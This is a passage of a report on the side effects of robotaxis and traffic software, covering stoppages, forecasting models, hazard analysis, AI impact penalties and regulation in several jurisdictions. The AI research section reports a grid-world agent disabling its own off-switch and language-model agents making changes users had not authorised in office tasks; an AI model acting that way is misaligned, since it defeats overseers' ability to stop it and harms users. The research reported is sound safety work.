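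More training for police and firefighters may not solve the problem. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, predicts that the work will become overwhelming as fleets grow and more companies arrive, each with its own procedures.

### How rare and how harmful

The operators argue that mass stoppages are rare and should not overshadow their safety record. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu reported that its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October 2026 with an "excellent" safety record. The police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and the San Francisco accounts include none attributed to the stalled cars. Stopping may also have prevented crashes,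 since a car that drives through a dark junction when its software is uncertain could kill somebody.

This is a strong argument against judging robotaxis by two bad evenings. But crash injury figures leave out patients who wait longer for an ambulance, and none of the accounts reports what happened to the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Past injuries are also a weak guide to a larger emergency. An earthquake could cut power and communications while increasing the need for ambulances, and SFMTA wants companies to plan for moving their cars off evacuation routes.

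Smaller group stoppages have continued. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. On 18 November, the company paused its service in the city after cars stalled on flooded streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Waymo's new procedures for dark signals could not have prevented either stoppage. Future stoppages could also be larger, because Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in March to more than 4,000 by the end of the year.

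## Methods for predicting side effects before deployment

Before the power cut, Waymo could have calculated how many requests its remote staff could answer in a minute and what would happen if more arrived. Other side effects, such as higher rents, are much harder to predict. Traffic planners have the most practice at this, because governments want to know what effects a road will have before they pay for it. Safety engineers and AI researchers have developed their own methods.

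### Travel demand models

Planners usually forecast traffic with a four-step model. They divide a region into zones and make four calculations:

1. Trip generation: how many trips start and end in each zone, given its households, cars and jobs.
2. Trip distribution: which zones those trips connect. Zones that are close or have many jobs attract more of them.
3. Mode choice: how many people drive, walk or take public transport, given the time and cost of each.
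4. Route assignment: which roads the cars use, usually at the user equilibrium.

The second and third steps need travel times, which only the fourth produces, so planners start with a guess. In a model with feedback, they put the new times back into the earlier steps and repeat the calculation until the times stop changing. The model can then predict that a faster road will draw people from buses or towards more distant shops. Without feedback, the trips stay fixed and only the routes change. The MIT forecasts of taxi pooling also kept the trips fixed.

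A standard formula for the delay on a road is

*t* = *t*₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (*v*/*c*)⁴),

where *t*₀ is the travel time on the empty road, *v* the number of cars an hour and *c* the road's capacity. Suppose a road takes 20 minutes when empty and has 4,000 cars an hour, exactly its capacity. The trip takes 20 × 1.15 = 23 minutes. Better signal timing then raises capacity by 10 per cent, to 4,400. If traffic stays the same, *v*/*c* falls to 0.909 and the trip takes 22.05 minutes.

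If traffic has an elasticity of −1 with respect to travel time, a 1 per cent cut in travel time attracts about 1 per cent more cars. At 22.05 minutes, 4,173 cars an hour would use the road, but that many cars would raise the travel time to 22.43 minutes, at which only 4,102 would come. Repeating the calculation until the figures stop changing gives 4,123 cars an hour and a travel time of 22.31 minutes.

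| | Cars per hour | Trip time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4,000 | 23.00 min | – |
| After, fixed demand | 4,000 | 22.05 min | 57 seconds |
| After, elasticity of −1 to travel time | 4,123 | 22.31 min | 41 seconds |
| After, traffic grows as much as capacity | 4,400 | 23.00 min | 0 seconds |

Traffic grows by only 3 per cent, but each driver loses 28 per cent of the expected saving. On a more crowded road, starting with 4,800 cars an hour, each driver would lose 42 per cent. The last row applies Duranton and Turner's long-run result for interstates. The assumed elasticity is plausible for the short run, because Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, cite studies in which 10 per cent more capacity brought 3 to 5 per cent more traffic.

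Næss and colleagues had a consultancy assess Nordhavnsvej, a planned 1.65-kilometre road in Copenhagen, with and without induced traffic:

| Forecast for Nordhavnsvej | Without induced traffic | With induced traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per day | 21,740 | 22,820 |
| Value of time saved (million kroner) | 4,589 | 2,749 |
| Benefits minus costs (million kroner) | 2,157 | 403 |
| Change in CO₂ in the opening year (tonnes) | −897 | +1,525 |

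In one forecast, induced traffic of 5 per cent removed 40 per cent of the time savings and turned a fall in emissions into a rise. In another, for a planned motorway with little congestion, induced traffic was about twice as large in percentage terms but cut the time savings by only 2.7 per cent. Neither forecast allowed for people moving house. Streetsblog describes a 2005 study of a suburban highway in California that did. The highway's net benefits fell by half if it led 60,000 people, about 2 per cent of the region's population, to move to the suburbs.

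Analysts sometimes leave induced traffic out of a forecast even when they have a model that includes it. Næss and colleagues found that this had happened in a recent assessment of extra motorway capacity on a Danish bridge. A member of the Danish parliament told them that politicians had counted induced traffic when they needed toll revenue to fund a link, but were less keen to count it in the environmental assessment.

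### How accurate traffic forecasts have been

Half of the road forecasts in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) missed actual traffic by more than 20 per cent. On average, traffic was 9.5 per cent above forecast. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 208 road and rail projects in 14 countries. It reports that rail lines carried 51.4 per cent fewer passengers than forecast and that forecasts had not become more accurate in 30 years.

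Road forecasts have since become more accurate, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*. For projects that opened in the 1990s, the average gap between forecast and actual traffic was 28.1 per cent. The average gap still varies between agencies, from 13.7 per cent at the most accurate to 32 per cent at the least accurate.

Even 13.7 per cent is more than twice the 5 per cent that ride-hailing added to driving in San Francisco. The models are still useful for predicting such effects, because planners can run the same model with and without a new service. An error in the population forecast, for example, affects both runs and largely cancels out in the comparison, but an error in predicting how people will respond to the service does not. Planners fit the models to surveys of past travel, which include no robotaxi passengers, so researchers gave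 families chauffeurs to simulate having a self-driving car.

### Simulated people and simulated landlords

Agent-based models simulate individual people instead of totals for each zone. In MATSim, an open-source program, each simulated person has a plan for the day, such as driving to work at 7:40 and shopping on the way home. The program runs all the plans together on the same roads and scores each one. Time spent on activities raises the score, while travelling or arriving late lowers it. Some people then try another route, departure time or means of transport, and over many repetitions they keep the plans that score well. The result resembles a user equilibrium for whole days.

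This approach can show who gains or loses, and where empty robotaxis would be at 8:30 in the morning. It requires a realistic artificial population and assumptions about how much people mind waiting, walking or being late. Zeiter and colleagues explain that MATSim treats the cars on each road as a queue, while SUMO, the program used in their Alpine study and the Italian navigation simulations, follows every car's acceleration and lane changes. This detail matters for estimating exhaust emissions, since stop-and-go traffic in a simulated Madrid roundabout that they cite emitted 42.6 per cent more nitrogen oxides than free-flowing traffic. But they also cite a review of 50 tests of emission models, which found no evidence that complex models were systematically more accurate than simple ones.

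MATSim rarely includes changes in shops, rents or jobs because it repeats a single day and keeps homes and businesses in the same places. Rents change over years and depend on landlords and builders, who are not in the simulation. To include these changes, planners also need a land-use model. UrbanSim, one of the best known, simulates households moving, firms choosing premises and developers building, usually a year at a time. It takes travel times from a transport model and returns the new locations of homes and jobs. It needs data on buildings, households, jobs, property prices and planning rules, ideally for several past years.

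PECAS, another land-use model, tracks the exchange of goods, labour and floor space between zones, so it also needs regional economic accounts. Economists use smaller models, in which people choose where to live and work and the model solves for the resulting wages and rents. These models need data on wages, rents and commuting flows for each neighbourhood.

A land-use model could probably have predicted that rents would rise in places with poor public transport, as Gorback later found, if someone had entered the shorter travel times that Uber would bring. The predicted size of the rise would have depended on a guess about how many people would use the service. Land-use models have no variable for restaurant reviews, so none would have predicted that reviews in Austin would get worse.

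### Pilots and staged rollout

A trial on real streets avoids having to guess how people will behave, but a small one can miss effects that matter at full scale. Suppose a pilot adds four robotaxis an hour to the road in the earlier example, before its capacity rises. By the delay formula, they would add 0.7 seconds to a 23-minute trip, too little to detect. A hundred times as many cars would add 84 seconds. The company could truthfully report "no measurable effect on traffic" after its pilot, even though the formula could have predicted the larger delay.

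Some side effects reverse as adoption grows. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues report in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* that, in the Italian navigation simulations, Rome's emissions in heavy traffic were lowest when 20 per cent of drivers followed Bing's directions, but full adoption raised them above the level with no app. A trial at 20 per cent adoption would therefore have supported a rollout that increased emissions.

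Trials like Google's switchback experiment can measure effects across a whole city, but a trial that lasts only a few months cannot show whether people will move house. Pilots also often attract enthusiastic volunteers and get extra attention from staff, so they may go better than the full service would.

In a staged rollout, a company expands in steps and measures the effects at each one. A stopping rule, written beforehand, specifies which results will halt the expansion. A city might let a robotaxi fleet grow from 250 cars to 500 and then 1,000, but pause if buses slow by more than 3 per cent relative to those in a similar city, or if cars wait more than a minute for remote help during a simulated power cut. Repeating such a drill as the fleet grew might have exposed Waymo's shortage of staff.

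Deciding on the limits beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but too many limits cause false alarms. If a city monitors ten independent measures and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its limit by luck, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. To reduce false alarms, the city can set limits that are less likely to be crossed by chance, or repeat a measurement before it acts. Monitoring can still miss slow effects, because rents may start to rise only after the company has completed the last stage.

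### Hazard analysis, scenarios and consultation

Engineers traditionally looked for hazards by asking which part might break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what could cause each failure.

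In San Francisco, one such instruction was the remote operator's confirmation that a car could cross a junction where the traffic lights were out. An analyst who asked what happens if the confirmation comes late would find that the car blocks the junction. The analyst would then ask what could delay hundreds of confirmations at once, and a power cut is an obvious candidate. This is easy to say in hindsight, but an analyst using the method would ask this question even without data on earlier mass stoppages.

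Leveson has described a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, in which experts applied several methods to the design of a nuclear plant. Only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident that the analysts didn't know about. This is encouraging, but it is a single case reported by the method's inventor. STPA is also better suited to systems with identifiable controllers. A neighbourhood's rents can rise without anyone directing it, so an analyst would struggle to include the increase in an STPA diagram.

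Scenario planning can include such changes, because it only requires people to describe several plausible futures and check a decision against each. In one future, cheap shared robotaxis might empty a city's car parks, and in another, people might buy self-driving cars and need more parking. A garage that builders can later turn into flats makes sense in both. But scenarios usually have no probabilities attached, so they are hard to evaluate afterwards.

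Bellenguez and colleagues use a related exercise to teach computer science students. While the students design a navigation app, they consider how it could affect residents, parents, lorry drivers and local councils. The exercise draws on newspaper reports of harm that apps have already caused, so it can't show whether the students would have foreseen that harm. The teachers also warn that no such overview is complete.

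People who will live or work with a system often know things its designers don't, as Boston's parents and Louisville's bus staff did. Consulting them can reveal what a model leaves out, but these cases don't show how often it does, since people remember warnings that came true better than false ones. Local knowledge can also be wrong about causes, as the state's traffic counts suggested in Leonia.

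### Penalties for side effects in AI research

AI researchers have tried to make software avoid side effects that its designers never listed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective does not include the vase. The designers could penalize breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for changing the environment, which they regard as a proxy for preventing negative externalities (harm to other people, such as the delay each driver causes).

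The penalty needs a baseline. If the robot compares the room with its original state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the robot instead compares the room with how it would be had the robot never acted, it may undo its own work. After earning a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, it may put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline they adopted from the work on attainable utility described below.

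Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the situations that an action puts out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*₁(*s*), 0).

Here *N* is the number of possible situations, *R*₀(*s*) is how easily the robot could reach situation *s* after doing nothing, and *R*₁(*s*) is how easily it could reach it after the action. The robot maximises its task reward minus *β* × *d*, where *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

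Suppose a robot must go from a door to a desk. The direct route earns 1 point but breaks a vase, and a detour earns 0.9. There are four possible situations, since the robot can be at the door or the desk with the vase intact or broken. After doing nothing, the robot can still reach all four. After breaking the vase, it can reach only two, so *d* = 2/4 = 0.5. The detour leaves all four reachable, so its *d* is 0. The direct route scores 1 − 0.5*β*, which is worse than 0.9 if *β* is above 0.2. If the task is instead to make an omelette, which requires breaking an egg, and the reward and *d* are the same as for the direct route, the robot will break the egg only if *β* is below 2. With a weight between 0.2 and 2, the robot avoids breaking the vase but still makes the omelette.

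*Attainable utility preservation* replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some extra goals and penalise actions that change how well it could achieve them:

task reward − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(nothing).

*Qᵢ* is the best score the agent could still get on extra goal *i*, and *λ* is the weight. Suppose the robot has two extra goals, keeping the vase intact and being near the door, and could score 10 on each after doing nothing. After the direct route, it could score 0 and 9, so the penalty is 11/20, or 0.55. After the detour, it could score 10 and 8, so the penalty is 0.1. With Turner and colleagues' usual weight of 0.67, the direct route is worth 0.63 and the detour 0.83.

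Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds and found that five extra goals, chosen at random, were enough for it to work well. But a version that looked only one step ahead disabled its own off-switch, because the effect of doing so came later. The same problem could arise with transport software, since many of its effects appear years later.

### Where change is the purpose

Impact regularizers penalize an AI system for changing its surroundings relative to a baseline, such as what would happen if it did nothing. A robot that must avoid breaking a vase can do its job while leaving most of the room unchanged, but a ride-hailing service succeeds only if people travel differently, and a traffic light changes somebody's trip every time it turns green. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out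 that doing nothing is not a safe baseline for a car on a motorway. It is also unsafe for a traffic light, since one road would stay red. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty stops the system from acting and a weak one allows harm. Lindner and colleagues note that if a designer lowers the penalty's weight step by step, the system may go directly from doing nothing to causing harm.

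Simple penalties also treat good and bad changes alike. In Lindner and colleagues' example, software that minimises the weight of a chemical plant's waste may produce a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. A dispatcher with a similar penalty would penalise the opening of a restaurant and the eviction of a tenant equally. The designers could give different changes different values, but they would then have to foresee those changes, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

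Another problem is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes. A robotaxi fleet can reach its goals just as well after a taxi driver has lost half their income.

Recent work addresses parts of this problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse. That would permit useful changes, but Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to reach its goals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the expected outcome and subtracts an estimated rate of harm relative to a reference action. This comes closer to what a city needs, if someone can estimate the harm. *RLVP* (2026) finds that a penalty alone teaches an agent to do nothing, so it adds a reward for the result.

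*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a system that raises the weight after a harmful action and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. The system worked in tests on programming tasks and text-based games. But it has to detect harm soon after the action, so a rent increase three years later would come too late for it to adjust the weight.

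Other researchers test AI agents for side effects before release. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the user's goal. Most came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked for clarification first. When these requests were excluded, the share among successful runs was 4.1 per cent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also found harmful side effects when capable models carried out long computer tasks.

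Checking actions against a list of permissions works well for an office assistant but would have revealed little wrong with most of the transport systems. Waze was allowed to recommend side streets, and Uber was allowed to pick up passengers. The harm came from the combined effect of many permitted actions and from how people responded to them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. San Francisco's county published its estimate of ride-hailing's effect on congestion only in 2018, when ride-hailing cars already made up a large part of the city's traffic.

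One reply to the Collingridge dilemma is that it exaggerates how little can be known early, since the direction of ride-hailing's effect on traffic was foreseeable. A city can also let others go first. Vancouver kept ride-hailing out until 2020 and could learn from dozens of other cities, but its residents went without the service for years, and the approach fails if every city waits. Supporters of constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, want the people affected to take part throughout the design, so that control doesn't depend on a single early decision. This takes time, and a company whose competitors won't wait has little reason to agree to it.

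Collingridge's own answer was to accept that people will make mistakes and to choose technologies that are easy to correct. Boston could easily cancel its school timetable, while Louisville could not. Software seems to suit this approach because a company can reverse an update overnight, but doing so does not repay a taxi driver's medallion loan or give a tenant back a flat that someone else now rents.

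## What regulators require before deployment

The permit process is a government's best chance to ask about side effects while they are still easy to avoid. Robotaxi companies need permits in most places, but the rules mainly concern whether the car drives safely. Other transport software has faced less scrutiny. Uber entered many cities before they had rules for it, and navigation companies need no permit to route drivers onto side streets.

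### Two agencies in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car can drive itself safely and approves the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which it may do so. A company that also wants to carry passengers applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates Uber and Lyft. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) lists what the company needs: the DMV's permit, at least 30 days of driving by one representative car, and a plan for keeping passengers safe. The plan must explain, for example, how a passenger will find the right car and how staff will respond to a hostile person outside it.

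The goals of the commission's robotaxi programme are to protect passengers, serve disabled people, improve transport in poorer communities and reduce emissions. But the commission chose to collect data instead of setting targets, so a company can get a permit without showing that it will reduce emissions or serve poorer areas.

### The vote of August 2023

By mid-2023, Waymo was already allowed to give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco and to charge for rides with a safety driver. It wanted to charge for driverless rides too. The city's transport agencies asked the commission to keep robotaxis out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in fixed steps. They also wanted performance data made public for 30 days before each expansion. Waymo had 38 letters of support, including some from groups for blind people and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

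Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports that the commission approved Waymo's application on 10 August by three votes to one. It set no limits on hours, area or fleet size beyond those in the DMV's permit. Its staff ruled the city's protest improper because a protest may not reopen an earlier commission decision or rest purely on policy objections. The commission also declined to question the DMV's approval of Waymo's cars for the whole city at all hours.

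The commission dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" and criticised its crash statistics. The city had apparently calculated its injury-crash rate from two crashes in about 1.9 million miles. That is 105 per 100 million miles, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 380. The criticism was sound, but the same small sample was also weak evidence for the commission's view that Waymo had a good safety record.

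The city lacked better figures partly because the commission had not required companies to report unplanned stops, or even track them. In *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the city explained that it relied on incidents that residents and city workers happened to report, almost 600 between June 2022 and June 2023. The city had acknowledged that most of the incidents it documented before its January 2023 protest involved other companies' cars.

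A state appeals court upheld Waymo's permit on 14 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the judges could overturn the California Public Utilities Commission's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. The judges accepted that the commission could focus on passengers and rely on the DMV for road safety. Neither agency has to estimate how thousands of robotaxis would affect traffic, bus ridership or drivers' incomes before it issues a permit.

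At the same meeting in August 2023, the commission approved a larger service by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked junctions and emergency vehicles. The DMV could formally penalise Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after allegations that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained it.

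### What a new office has to estimate

The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to study a project's possible effects before they approve it. San Francisco had argued since 2020 that robotaxi permits needed such a study (SFCTA, 2020). In 2023 it pointed to research on the extra car trips that ride-hailing causes, and noted that the law applies if a project *may* do significant harm. The commission replied that the effects of its initial permits were "far too speculative to undertake environmental review", and that the permits would produce the data a review would need. The city objected that this meant running a project to find out what damage it does.

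In 2016, San Francisco's planning commission made vehicle miles traveled the city's measure of traffic effects in environmental review, according to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program* (2025). The developer of a proposed office whose 500 workers would each drive 16 miles a day may therefore have to account for 8,000 miles of driving a day. Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in California in 2025, or about 183,000 a day, as much as 23 such offices, but nobody had to forecast those miles. Some of them replaced other driving, but so would some of the miles driven to a new office by workers who used to commute elsewhere. Not all buildings face this kind of review, however, since California exempted much new housing in built-up areas from it in 2025.

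Forecasts of robotaxi traffic varied enormously, as the commission said, but by 2023 it could have used San Francisco's measurements of ride-hailing to estimate a range. It had instead promised to evaluate the programme's data in a later phase, when parties could raise environmental review again. It opened a new proceeding in August 2025. The issues listed in the draft of CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* include children travelling alone, airports and cars built without controls for a human driver, but the list has no heading for traffic, environmental or economic effects. The proposed *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), issued that September, deals mostly with administrative matters such as exemptions and the reinstatement of permits.

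### Who sees the data

Robotaxi companies in California send the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a report every quarter. Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) describes the original requirements, which included trip times, the census tracts where trips began and ended, the number of passengers and the miles driven empty. A company that considers some of this confidential also submits a redacted version, which the commission posts online, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks the filings, notes that companies may black out trip details or entire tables while the commission considers their confidentiality claims. A city cannot tell from the remaining monthly totals whether robotaxis are slowing a particular bus route.

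A published record of one trip from a house to a clinic could identify the passenger, and competitors could use a company's trip data to find its busiest areas. Publishing only totals for small areas would reduce both problems, but officials and companies disagree about how small the areas should be. In a similar dispute over ride-hailing reports, the commission proposed letting companies publish postal codes instead of exact coordinates. San Francisco's county transportation authority objected in a filing posted by SFMTA and asked for census blocks, which are much smaller. A San Francisco postal code can cover tens of thousands of residents, so data at that level gives little information about any one street.

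In November 2024, the commission announced that companies must also report individual incidents, including stoppages, and file collision reports within a day (CPUC, 2024). The DMV followed in April 2026 with what it called a comprehensive update to its rules (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must now test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they can test it without one. They must also report total mileage and have staff answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, a standard that Waymo did not meet during the San Francisco power cut.

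Companies must also report "immobilizations" to the DMV, but only when someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's stops during the power cut would not count, because the cars later drove on by themselves. Such stops can still do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance for ten minutes. The commission's reports on stoppages may cover them.

The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours instead of choosing between a full suspension and an informal deal. Police previously could not give a robotaxi an ordinary traffic ticket, because a driver has to sign it. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must respond to within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Assembly committee notes that the notice carries no set penalty.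 The DMV's new powers are also aimed at safety and compliance. It could shrink a fleet for repeatedly blocking fire engines, but apparently not for drawing passengers away from buses.

### Road traffic in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. Software that detects a car going the wrong way in a tunnel and closes the entrance would probably qualify. Software that retimes traffic lights is a harder case, because its main purpose is to reduce delay. A navigation app probably does not qualify, because it advises drivers rather than managing the road. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some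 ordinary mathematical optimisation from the Act's definition of AI.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The assessment covers only risks that the provider can reduce through the system's design or by giving users better technical information. A rise in rents along a faster road would therefore be very hard to include.

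Article 27 requires a broader assessment from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services. Before they use a high-risk system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer and what they will do if it occurs. But the article exempts the whole infrastructure category, including road traffic. A city would have to assess software that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit, but not safety software that controls its junctions. Traffic systems are also registered nationally rather than in the EU's central database, much of which is public.

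Robotaxis mostly come under EU vehicle-approval law, which is also concerned mainly with safety, rather than the AI Act's main duties. The Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply to anyone. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Britain, China and Canada

| Place | What has to be assessed beforehand | Do economic and social effects count? | Who sees the results |
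|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety of the car and its passengers | As goals, but not as conditions for a permit | Regulators; the public gets redacted reports |
| EU (AI Act, traffic systems) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mostly not | Mainly national regulators |
| Britain | Whether the car is safe enough; the views of affected authorities | Access for older and disabled passengers does | Regulators; permit holders publish some reports |
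| China | Safety in staged tests, city by city | No general requirement | Mainly city and national officials |
| Canada (federal systems) | A scored questionnaire about the system's effects | Yes, including economic interests | The public |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates a permit for driverless passenger services. Before granting one, the government must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be substantially affected. If the service resembles a taxi, the local taxi-licensing authority must consent. In London that authority is Transport for London, which gives it a veto over such services that San Francisco lacks. In 2025 the government decided to bring these permits forward so that pilots could begin in spring 2026, before the Act takes full effect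 in late 2027. Driverless taxis reached London in 2026, too recently for anyone to know how well the consultation works.

In China, cities such as Shenzhen, Beijing and Wuhan issue their own permits, and companies typically progress from tests with a safety driver to paid driverless rides. Under national guidance from 2023, companies should have at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 operators instead of 70. The rule would prevent a backlog like the one in San Francisco, and it preserves some jobs, but it takes away much of the saving from removing drivers. It also does not help if the cars lose their connection, as may have happened in Wuhan before the national authorities paused new permits.

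Canada's federal departments have to complete an *algorithmic impact assessment* before they use software to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as the environment. The answers produce a score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements, such as outside review or a final decision by a human. Departments publish the results. This assessment comes closest to covering the effects described in this report, but it does not apply to provinces, cities or private companies, so Toronto could retime its traffic lights and Uber could change its fares without one.

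### The dispute over city powers

Cities deal with the blocked buses and angry residents that robotaxis leave behind, but many have little power over the cars. NACTO describes three common situations in the United States: Florida and Texas forbid cities from regulating robotaxis at all, California runs the permit system itself, and Washington and Illinois are still working out their rules and may leave some authority to cities. City staff rarely get data on how robotaxis affect congestion. Most cities also collect no fee from the companies, so they take employees off other projects to do the extra work.

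Los Angeles's transportation department asked the CPUC to let cities issue permits and decide how many robotaxis could operate and where. It also wanted live data from the cars. The commission refused to delegate its authority and replied that cities could enforce traffic law. San Francisco said it could not do that without a driver to ticket. SFMTA has since made narrower requests. It wants companies to give local authorities data on stoppages when asked, and to prepare emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow.

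The companies' strongest objection to city permits is that taxi trips often cross city boundaries. When a California bill proposed more local control, an industry association argued that companies might face different rules even in adjacent cities, according to Government Technology. City rules may also create problems for neighbouring places. Leonia's road closures pushed drivers and complaints into nearby towns, and a city that banned robotaxis from its centre at rush hour might similarly send them to wait next door. Neither problem is a reason to withhold data from cities, since a state could share it with all of them in the same format.

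Operators also argue that delay leads to deaths and that rules should address measured harm. The number of deaths depends on the size of the fleet. American drivers have about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 0.9 over the distance that Waymo drove in California in 2025. Even if Waymo's cars prevented every fatal crash, a one-year delay at that scale would have led to roughly one more death, along with a larger number of injuries. The toll would be much higher if a delay now also held back a far larger fleet later. But the cities mostly asked for data and gradual growth, which need not delay a small service.

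A regulator can reasonably demand proof of harm before it acts if someone is measuring that harm. In 2023, San Francisco could not produce rigorous figures on stoppages because the companies held the data and no rule required them to report it. A regulator that demands such proof therefore has to require the relevant data from the first day of service.

*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, argues that the social effects of robotaxis depend on how governments regulate them. It says acting early is politically easier because only a few companies would pay a robotaxi tax at present, whereas a tax on every mile driven would anger tens of millions of car owners. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known. A government can partly avoid this by creating the means to charge a fleet before it knows how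 high the charge should be.

The article also warns of monopoly. A larger fleet can offer shorter waits, which attract more passengers, whose fares pay for more cars. Waymo already had 22 per cent of app-based rides within San Francisco in late 2025. Uber and Lyft cannot raise fares too far because passengers can drive or take a bus, but this limit on fares would weaken if robotaxis led people to sell their cars and cities to cut bus routes. The article proposes letting any qualified company enter the market, banning contracts that lock customers in, and allowing passengers to compare services in one place. If one company still dominates, the article proposes requiring it to publish its fares and charge every rider the same price for the same trip.

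### Caps and charges after the fact

Setting conditions before approval works well for sudden, severe harms, such as a stalled fleet that blocks ambulances. It works less well for congestion, which grows gradually and is hard to forecast. A city can instead approve a service and then limit or charge it as the effects appear, and New York has tried both limits and charges.

In August 2018, New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible ones. The cap restrained the growth of the fleet, but its effect on traffic is hard to isolate because a state charge of $2.75 on most ride-hailing trips in the busiest part of Manhattan and a minimum pay rule for drivers both took effect in early 2019, and the pandemic followed a year later. The cap also does not limit how far each car is driven. If 80,000 cars go from 100 miles a day to 110,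 traffic from the fleet grows by 10 per cent without any new licences. The cap also made licences scarce, as the limit on taxi medallions had done, so many new drivers had to rent a car from someone who already held a licence.

The city also tried to limit empty driving directly. A 2019 rule would have required companies to reduce the share of time their cars spent without passengers in Manhattan's core, but a judge struck it down that December.

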